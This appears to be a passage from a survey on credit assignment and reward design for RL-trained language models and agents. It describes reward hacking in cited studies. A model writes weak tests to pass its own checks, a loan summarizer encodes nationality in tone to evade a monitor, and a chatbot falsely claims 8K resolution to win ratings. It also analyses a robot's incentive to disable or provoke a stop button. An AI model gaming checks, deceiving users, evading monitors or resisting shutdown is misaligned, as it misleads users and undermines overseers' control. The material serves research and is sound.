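| GRPO | Whole runs | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
| GRPO, larger budget | Whole runs | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0 |
| GiGPO | Turns from matching states | 39.3% | 43.6% | 1.0 |
| AT²PO | Branches that share a beginning | 41.0% | 44.8% | 1.0 |
| VinePPO | Sampled continuations | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2 |
| CRR | An alternative from a restored state | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| TWICE | The same, with shared luck | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

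Doubling GRPO's budget gained only 0.7 points, so these agents benefited more from better credit assignment than from more runs. Better credit assignment doesn't have to use many tokens. AT²PO, which builds its runs as a tree and compares the branches, did at least as well as VinePPO with less than a third of the tokens. TWICE also needs a search engine that always returns the same results for the same query. To get this, Surio and colleagues suggest storing web results during each training step.

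### When the comparison is fair

Zhang gives conditions under which comparisons like these are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out. The program must restore everything that affects what happens next, including anything the text doesn't show. Both actions must be possible in the restored state. After the decision, both runs must use the same policy, maximum length, scoring and rules for randomness. Sharing random numbers between the runs makes the comparison less noisy but doesn't change what it measures on average.

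The first condition is the easiest to break. As with the light in the lever example, giving a model the same text again doesn't restore what the text leaves out, such as the files on a computer. It may not even restore the model's internal state exactly. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much they differ before attributing a difference to the decision.

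Even an unbiased comparison depends on what the decision is compared with. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies restored-state comparison to agents that look for evidence, and points out that the credit depends on both the alternatives and the policy that finishes the run. Opening a relevant document might get +1 when compared with opening an empty file, but 0 when compared with opening another document with the same facts. About 12% of CRR's alternatives were actions that failed immediately, which makes the original decision look better than it was. Filtering them out only raised the result from 36.2% to 36.4% in a single run.

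### What the survey found missing

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, chosen from 92 candidates. Of the 69 papers, 56 propose a way to assign credit and 13 deal with closely related topics such as reward design. Among the 56, 21 concern single answers, 31 concern agents or both agents and single answers, and 4 concern teams of agents.

A closer audit of 42 of the papers found that 40 compared their method with training on a whole-episode score, and 39 tested what happened without the new credit rule. Fewer made the comparison fair or measured its reliability:

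| What the paper reported | Papers out of 42 |
| --- | --- |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Extra cost of assigning credit, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Variation between repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Repeated training was especially rare in the papers on single answers, where only 1 of 15 reported it. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. But a gain of two or three points is weak evidence for a new method if nobody knows how much the score varies between runs, or if the method used twice the computing power.

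For the same reason, Zhang declines to rank the methods, and notes that no paper had systematically compared using a fixed budget for more runs with using it for better credit assignment. Experiments by Li and by Surio, both published after the survey's cut-off, give a partial answer for two kinds of agent. Li and Surio each repeated their main training runs with three random seeds.

### When a penalty reaches the wrong part of an answer

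Finer credit also matters when a reward concerns only one part of what the model writes. Suppose a company wants its model to reason before giving the customer a short reply, so it deducts 1 point whenever the reply is longer than 100 words. GRPO applies the deduction to every token, including the reasoning before the reply. This is *feedback spillover*, in which a reward aimed at one part of an output also changes another part.

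Suppose the model's reasoning considers exceptions to a rule half the time. The reply is too long in 80% of these cases and in 20% of the others, so the average deduction is 0.5. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, reasoning that considers exceptions has an average advantage of −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, and reasoning that ignores them has an average advantage of +0.3. The model learns to stop considering exceptions, although the company only wanted shorter replies.

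This doesn't average out with more data, because long replies really are more common after that kind of reasoning. The model could have learned to consider the exceptions and then summarise them briefly. But the score doesn't distinguish between the two ways of shortening a reply, so GRPO rewards both.

The penalty affects the reasoning directly because the training program multiplies the update for each reasoning token by an advantage that includes the penalty. It also affects the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the reply, so an update meant for one can change the other.

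### Blocking the direct route

A *mask* can block direct credit. It is a list of ones and zeros that tells the training program which tokens a reward applies to. *MCPDisCo* (2026) uses two masks to train agents that call outside tools. One reward applies to the reasoning, and the other applies to the tool calls and the final answer:

update ∝ Σₜ (mₜᴿ · Aₜᴿ + mₜᵀ · Aₜᵀ) · ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

Here yₜ is a token and hₜ is the text before it. Aᴿ and Aᵀ are the advantages from the reasoning reward and the tool reward. mᴿ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for tokens in a tool call or final answer, and mᵀ is the reverse. A low score for a badly formed tool call therefore no longer directly discourages the reasoning that preceded it.

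Complete separation would be wrong for the company's model, because the model can learn to reason well only if the reward for correct replies reaches the reasoning. The company could apply that reward to every token and the length penalty only to the reply. Training would then directly push the model to write short replies after either kind of reasoning, but would not directly push it to ignore exceptions.

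*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses the opposite mask. It trains a model on questions without known answers and rewards each answer that agrees with the most common one in the group. The model could easily get this reward by making one popular answer more likely, whatever the reasoning, so the training program masks the answer and applies the reward only to the reasoning. The model's answers still change because they depend on the reasoning and the updated weights.

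*MCPDisCo* likewise acknowledges that masks don't make the two parts independent. The learner in the sofa example started climbing less when alone, although it was trained only with the owner present. Similarly, training only the replies to be brief can shorten the reasoning too, even though no reasoning tokens were penalized.

How much of the change carries over depends on how much the two tasks share inside the network. Using separate weights for the reasoning and the reply would prevent carryover through shared weights. The reply would still depend on the reasoning before it, so a change in one could alter the other.

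Sometimes the designer wants shorter reasoning but needs to keep the useful steps. A length penalty on the whole answer discourages the step that solved the problem as much as a pointless repetition. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and puts more of the length penalty on steps that raise it less. If a step raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the natural logarithm of the probability rises by about 1.1. If the next step leaves the probability at 60%, that step has contributed nothing and is a better target for the penalty.

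### Rewards that agree and rewards that conflict

Whether spillover does harm depends on what the other rewards favour. Suppose considering exceptions raises the chance of a correct reply from 40% to 70%, and a correct reply earns 1 point. These are the average advantages for the reasoning, again without the division:

| Reasoning | From accuracy | From the length penalty | Total if the penalty reaches the reasoning | Total with a mask |
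| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Considers exceptions | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Ignores exceptions | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The two rewards push the reasoning in opposite directions, and the penalty has the stronger effect unless a mask stops it from affecting the reasoning. A different penalty might push in the same direction as the accuracy reward. If the company deducted a point for wrong units in the reply, both rewards would favour reasoning that checks the units, and the spillover would speed up learning. If the length of the reply were unrelated to exceptions, the length penalty would push the model towards considering them as often as away from it, and would only add noise.

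Conflicts also cause trouble when the program adds the rewards together before comparing the answers. Suppose four answers can earn 1 point for being right and 1 for being short:

| Answer | Right | Short | Sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage if normalised separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
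| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO treats the first three answers as equally good. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that summing the rewards gives answers with the same total the same advantage, however that total is divided among the rewards.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward across the group before adding the results. In the example, this gives the right answer more credit because being right was rarer than being short. The wrong but short answers still get positive credit.

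Conflict between rewards can also amplify trivial differences. If two right answers have reward sums of 1.00 and 1.02, and two short but wrong ones have 1.00 and 0.98, the standard deviation is only 0.014. GRPO then gives the answer with 1.02 an advantage of +1.41 and the one with 0.98 an advantage of −1.41, although each differs from the average by 0.02. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to normalise rewards separately.

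Normalising each reward separately doesn't resolve a complete conflict between them. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They write that their method would produce non-zero advantages here, where GRPO gives zero. That is true of each reward by itself, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when the program adds them with equal weight. Somebody then has to decide which reward matters more.

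Liu and colleagues' method usually helped in tests. Over five runs of a small model learning to call tools, it scored higher than GRPO on both correct calls and correct format. In maths training that rewarded accuracy and short answers, accuracy began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with their method. On AIME problems, their method was up to 6.3% more accurate with one model and 2.3% with another, and it kept more answers within the length limit.

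Giving the more important reward a larger weight doesn't always settle a conflict. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn, the model may learn to optimize it regardless of the weights. Giving the easy reward only when the answer also earned the hard one worked better. In the example with four answers, the two short but wrong ones would then earn nothing, and only the right answer would get a positive advantage. But a model that is rarely right would seldom get any reward for being short.

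## How to design rewards that do not contradict themselves

Designers often find reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers did this in all eight driving projects whose teams described their process. They wrote a weighted sum of things they wanted, trained a program on it, and changed the sum until the program drove acceptably. Of the ten papers the study examined closely, only one fully reported its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

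Even experts make mistakes when designing rewards, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which cites a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues. That study's subtitle names two dangers, overfitting and invalid task specifications. Language models can now write and revise reward functions too, but intuition about how to improve the process is still unreliable. *A Bird's-Eye View* tested 30 design choices for such systems, and only four clearly helped.

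A designer can check the six rules below before paying for any training.

### Let the learner perceive what the reward depends on

The learner that pressed a lever beside a hidden light could learn only the average effect of a press. A designer can check for this problem by listing everything the reward program reads and everything the learner can observe or remember. Anything that appears only in the first list may cause contradictory reinforcement. A memory or a reward machine can store a cue that the learner sees and needs later.

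Each added cue gives the learner more situations to learn about, and some cues are dangerous to reveal. A learner that can tell whether a reviewer is watching can learn to break rules when nobody is. If possible, it is better to make the reward independent of the reviewer's presence than to reveal that cue.

Whoever gives the reward needs the relevant information too. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers judged from video whether simulated robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on one set of arm-control tasks, but at only 0.36 on a set of care tasks, where success could depend on how hard the robot pressed on a patient's arm.

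### Reward results, or charge for steps backwards

A learner can exploit a bonus for progress, like a bonus for corrections, by first creating something to improve. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing program that earned extra points for hitting green blocks along the track. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race.

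The designer can add up the rewards around every loop that brings the learner back to where it started. If the total is positive, the learner can gain reward by repeating the loop, and potential-based shaping removes that gain.

Rewarding only the final result is simpler, but the reward then comes late and rarely. The result can also be hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. A better definition would also require the red block to be upright and directly above the blue one.

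### Treat relative feedback as relative

TAMER treats praise as a fixed measure of an action's worth. When a TurtleBot learned with TAMER, a small reward made it unlearn a behaviour. If trainers judge a learner against its current behaviour, the program should treat their scores as advantages, as COACH does, or compare only scores given close together in time.

The virtual dog study suggests a test in which the designer shows people the same recorded behaviour after either worse or better examples. If their scores change with the examples, the feedback is at least partly relative.

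Relative scores go out of date as the learner improves, so the designer can't safely pool them across stages of training. They also don't show whether an answer is good enough, because if a model writes two dangerous answers, the less dangerous one still wins the comparison.

### Shorten or mark the delay

When a reward is delayed, irrelevant actions taken in the meantime can receive credit for it. The designer can estimate the effect of the delay by calculating how much credit would go to the action that led to the reward.

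A time stamp, or a signal right after the useful action, can connect that action to its later reward. If the signal itself earns reward, however, the learner may find a way to produce the signal without achieving the result. A changeover delay, which withholds reward for a short time after the learner switches options, helps prevent the learner from crediting the reward to the switch itself, but it also postpones the reward for a sensible switch.

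### Vary each cue independently of the behaviour

The program that learned to run right instead of seeking a coin was trained only on levels with the coin on the right. For each cue, the designer can draw the two-by-two table from the sofa example and count the training cases in each cell. Two rules that agree on every training case may differ in an empty cell.

Each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of combinations, so ten cues give 1,024. Some combinations never occur in training, however varied it is, such as a lie that nobody detects but somebody punishes.

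### Calculate what lazy and perverse policies would earn

Before training, the designer should calculate the return for doing nothing, ending the task at once, repeating one rewarded action and interfering with the sensors. If any of these has a higher return than the intended behaviour, the reward needs changing. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for having a spider in view, which the learner can avoid by closing its eyes even though the spider is still there.

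*A Bird's-Eye View* applied this kind of test to simulated humanoid robots meant to walk and crawl. The researchers wrote one program that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the best learned policies. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of that reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

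This test finds only the exploits that somebody thinks of, so checking the reward against recorded behaviour can help. CARD, a method in *A Bird's-Eye View*, checks whether a proposed reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, though it can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really think.

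### Should people judge before or after the consequences?

Immediate ratings avoid a delay, but they depend on what the rater expects to happen. A chatbot can raise those expectations by making false promises. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on later ratings would remove the incentive to make such promises.

In the main task, a customer with a particular need, such as a television with 8K resolution, chose among three products. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the need had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

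In ordinary training, the customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS), a model simulated the outcome of the purchase before the customer gave a rating. During training, a larger language model played the customer and usually simulated the outcome too, so nobody had to buy and use a television before the chatbot could be rated.

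These are the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| When the simulated customer gave the rating | Average rating | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the larger model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After the chatbot's own model simulated the outcome | 0.49 | +0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left the simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their need. In one example, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the products had it.

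Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person used one version, rated it, learned whether any purchase met the need, and rated it again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
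| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer could not tell from those ratings which one was misleading people.

The simulated outcome needs to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the facts. One way to ensure this is to keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, which explains how the chatbot's own, less accurate model could still help.

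How far ahead the rater needs to see depends on the discount factor. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

Hindsight works unusually well in the shopping task because one fact shows whether the purchase was a mistake. The consequences of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases will need simulations that adapt to the person's situation.

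### How far back should credit run?

Judging actions by their consequences creates a different risk if the learner can influence how those consequences are scored. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), stops credit from passing between steps. The learner chooses each action to maximise:

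immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. At the warehouse junction, turning right earns 4 at once and turning left earns nothing yet. Without approval, a MONA robot would turn right. If the overseer foresees the large parcel and gives the left turn an approval of 8.1, the robot turns left. But if the overseer doesn't know about the parcel, the robot won't learn to fetch it, even if it finds the parcel by chance.

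Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both the same rewards.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

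In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary instead, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

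Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but not the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality. Both models avoided the monitor's penalties, so those penalties alone couldn't be used to tell the models apart.

The third task was a grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole added 1 to the reward, each step subtracted 0.01, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Getting the second box in this way increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned this strategy, but the MONA agent didn't.

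The researchers also tested poor approval in this task by adding noise to the overseer's estimates. The agent then had to plan further ahead to do the job at all, but they could still find a planning distance at which it worked well without using the trick.

### What MONA costs

MONA protects against multi-step hacks only if the approval doesn't depend on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, the frozen copy responded to the tone, and the hack returned.

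The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it looked like a blunder, and people understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

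A learner trained with MONA can do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do from the next state, the learner does at least as well as the expert. With perfect approval, it finds an optimal policy. Overseers can also recognise good plans that they couldn't produce themselves.

MONA doesn't prevent undesired behaviour within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for more capable systems whose tricks people might not detect, and they don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

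They also disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. They see flattery and false promises as single-step problems, and would rather help the overseer judge better than show it what happened.

The experiments suggest that the choice of method depends on what the learner can influence. The shopping chatbot could mislead the customer but couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution, so judging later helped. The loan model's summary influenced the decision that produced the later score, so judging by outcomes rewarded the hidden message. A learner that can both mislead people and influence the later outcome needs more protection than either method gives alone.

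### When means become ends

MONA's approval rewards steps that lead to a goal. A learner that adds up such rewards over many steps may keep repeating the preparatory step and never reach the goal. MONA avoids this error because its learner doesn't add up approval across steps.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how small the mistake can be. Its example has three states, which could be waiting, preparing and reaching a goal. Suppose it takes 100 steps on average to get from waiting to preparing. Preparing gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, and the agent then goes back to waiting. The full cycle gives a total reward of 19 over an average of 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

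Now suppose the designer gives preparation a reward of +1 because it is useful. Under this reward, the cycle earns 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparation state earns 1. The agent therefore prepares forever, and its true reward is -1 per step, the worst possible result.

The same error can enter a reward model trained on human comparisons. People may prefer one clip to another because of where it is likely to lead. If training treats their choices as judgments only of what happens in the clip, the model learns to reward promising situations immediately. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level.

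Marklund and colleagues identify two warning signs of severe failure: the agent can't return to the real goal often, and it can easily remain in a state that helps it reach the goal but has no reward of its own. They prove this failure only for their three-state example. Potential-based shaping avoids it because the agent doesn't keep earning a bonus for staying in the same state.

### Tasks that an ordinary reward can't express

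A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks can't be expressed with such a reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent knows only its position.

A variation on another of their examples shows why. A worker alternates between two benches, each with a hammer and a saw. The worker should use a different tool at each bench, but it doesn't matter which tool goes with which bench. The designer can set four rewards, one for each tool at each bench.

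| Policy | Reward at bench 1 | Reward at bench 2 | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer, then saw | h₁ | s₂ | Yes |
| Saw, then hammer | s₁ | h₂ | Yes |
| Hammer at both | h₁ | h₂ | No |
| Saw at both | s₁ | s₂ | No |

The two acceptable policies together earn h₁ + s₂ + s₁ + h₂. The two unacceptable ones earn the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the worker remembers the last tool, the designer can solve this problem by rewarding the worker for switching tools.

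Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of a finite environment, which a designer has for a small grid but rarely for a real workplace. In tests on small random environments, nearly every setting included some tasks that no Markov reward could express.

They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Varying the environment can therefore reveal that the reward must depend on more information and that changing its values is not enough. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks that have several objectives, require caution about risk, or concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

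### An agent that works until told to stop

Suppose a robot should work until an operator presses a stop button. The simplest reward is 1 for every step of work. The robot then earns most by ignoring the button.

The designer adds a penalty of 1 for each step of work after the signal, while stopping earns 0. The robot can see and remember the signal, so it now stops when told. But it still loses future rewards whenever the operator presses the button, which gives it a reason to prevent the press. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if shutdown has a return of 0, an agent can benefit from preventing or causing shutdown, unless the agent expects exactly 0 from carrying on.

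Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step of work and the discount factor is 0.9, so working forever is worth 10. The operator presses the stop button after 10% of steps. The robot can give up one step's reward to disable the button or to provoke the operator into pressing it. The designer considers giving the robot a one-off bonus for stopping when told.

| Bonus for stopping | Return if the robot leaves the button alone | Return if it disables the button | Return if it provokes a stop |
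| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

The robot does best by disabling the button if the bonus is small, and by provoking the operator if it is large. Only a bonus between about 7.4 and 12.3 avoids both, and that range exists only because interfering with the button takes a step. If interfering took no steps, the bonus would have to be exactly 10.

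The right bonus also depends on the reward for working. If that reward rises to 2 per step, the correct bonus doubles to 20, and a robot with a bonus of 10 again does best by disabling the button. Rewarding each step towards shutting down would be worse because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, the agent might then stay on to keep collecting those rewards.

### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

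Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), approach the problem through the learning algorithm. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator did not mean to discourage it from going out.

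"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary override of a robot's actions, not as part of the task. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa differ in how they estimate what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes.

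Suppose the warehouse robot has time for only one box, and going outside takes an extra step. When the operator interrupts it outside, the override makes it come in without a box. Q-learning uses the full value of carrying the box, 1, and estimates the trip at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so going out looks better than sorting, which earns 0.6. Sarsa includes the interruptions, which lower the value of being outside to 0.5. It estimates the trip at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays inside.

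Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can reach every state from any other and keeps trying every action. The operator's override must therefore sometimes fail during learning, but its chance of working can rise towards 100%.

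A weaker version of the result also holds for an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment without random events. Such an agent is impractical to build, but the proof shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as algorithms that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be made so with a simple change. This matters for language models trained with PPO or GRPO, which are both policy-gradient methods.

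### A revised reward for stopping

The designer can apply the same idea to the working robot by stopping credit from crossing the signal:

1. Before the signal, each step of work earns 1. When the signal comes, the program updates earlier actions as if work would have continued, using its current estimate of what that work was worth.
2. After the signal, a separate episode begins. Working costs 1 per step, stopping costs nothing, and leaving the workplace tidy earns 1, once, at the end. None of these rewards affects actions before the signal.

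If the estimate is accurate, leaving the button alone is worth 10, while disabling it or provoking a stop is worth 9. A robot that never works earns 0 before the signal. The estimate serves the same purpose as the bonus, but it changes with the value of the work. Because the reward for tidiness is given only once, the robot has no reason to keep making and clearing up a mess.

The designer should also vary when the signal comes. If the operator always presses the button at the end of a job, the robot could learn to stop when the job is finished and ignore the button. Training should include jobs where the signal comes in the middle and jobs that finish without a signal.

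This design works only if the estimate stays between about 7.4 and 12.3. Below that range, the robot gains by disabling the button, and above it, by provoking a stop. The robot could also learn to provoke stops in situations that the program overrates, and the program can correct these errors only if the operator sometimes lets the work continue.

GRPO has no critic to supply the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted runs out of training is also likely to introduce bias. For example, if the operator stops the robot whenever it is about to drop a box, only the runs without an accident remain, and careless handling looks safe.

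Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If the operator will switch the robot off at 2 a.m., it should finish or safely pause its work beforehand, but a robot that learns as if no stop will ever come has no reason to prepare for one.
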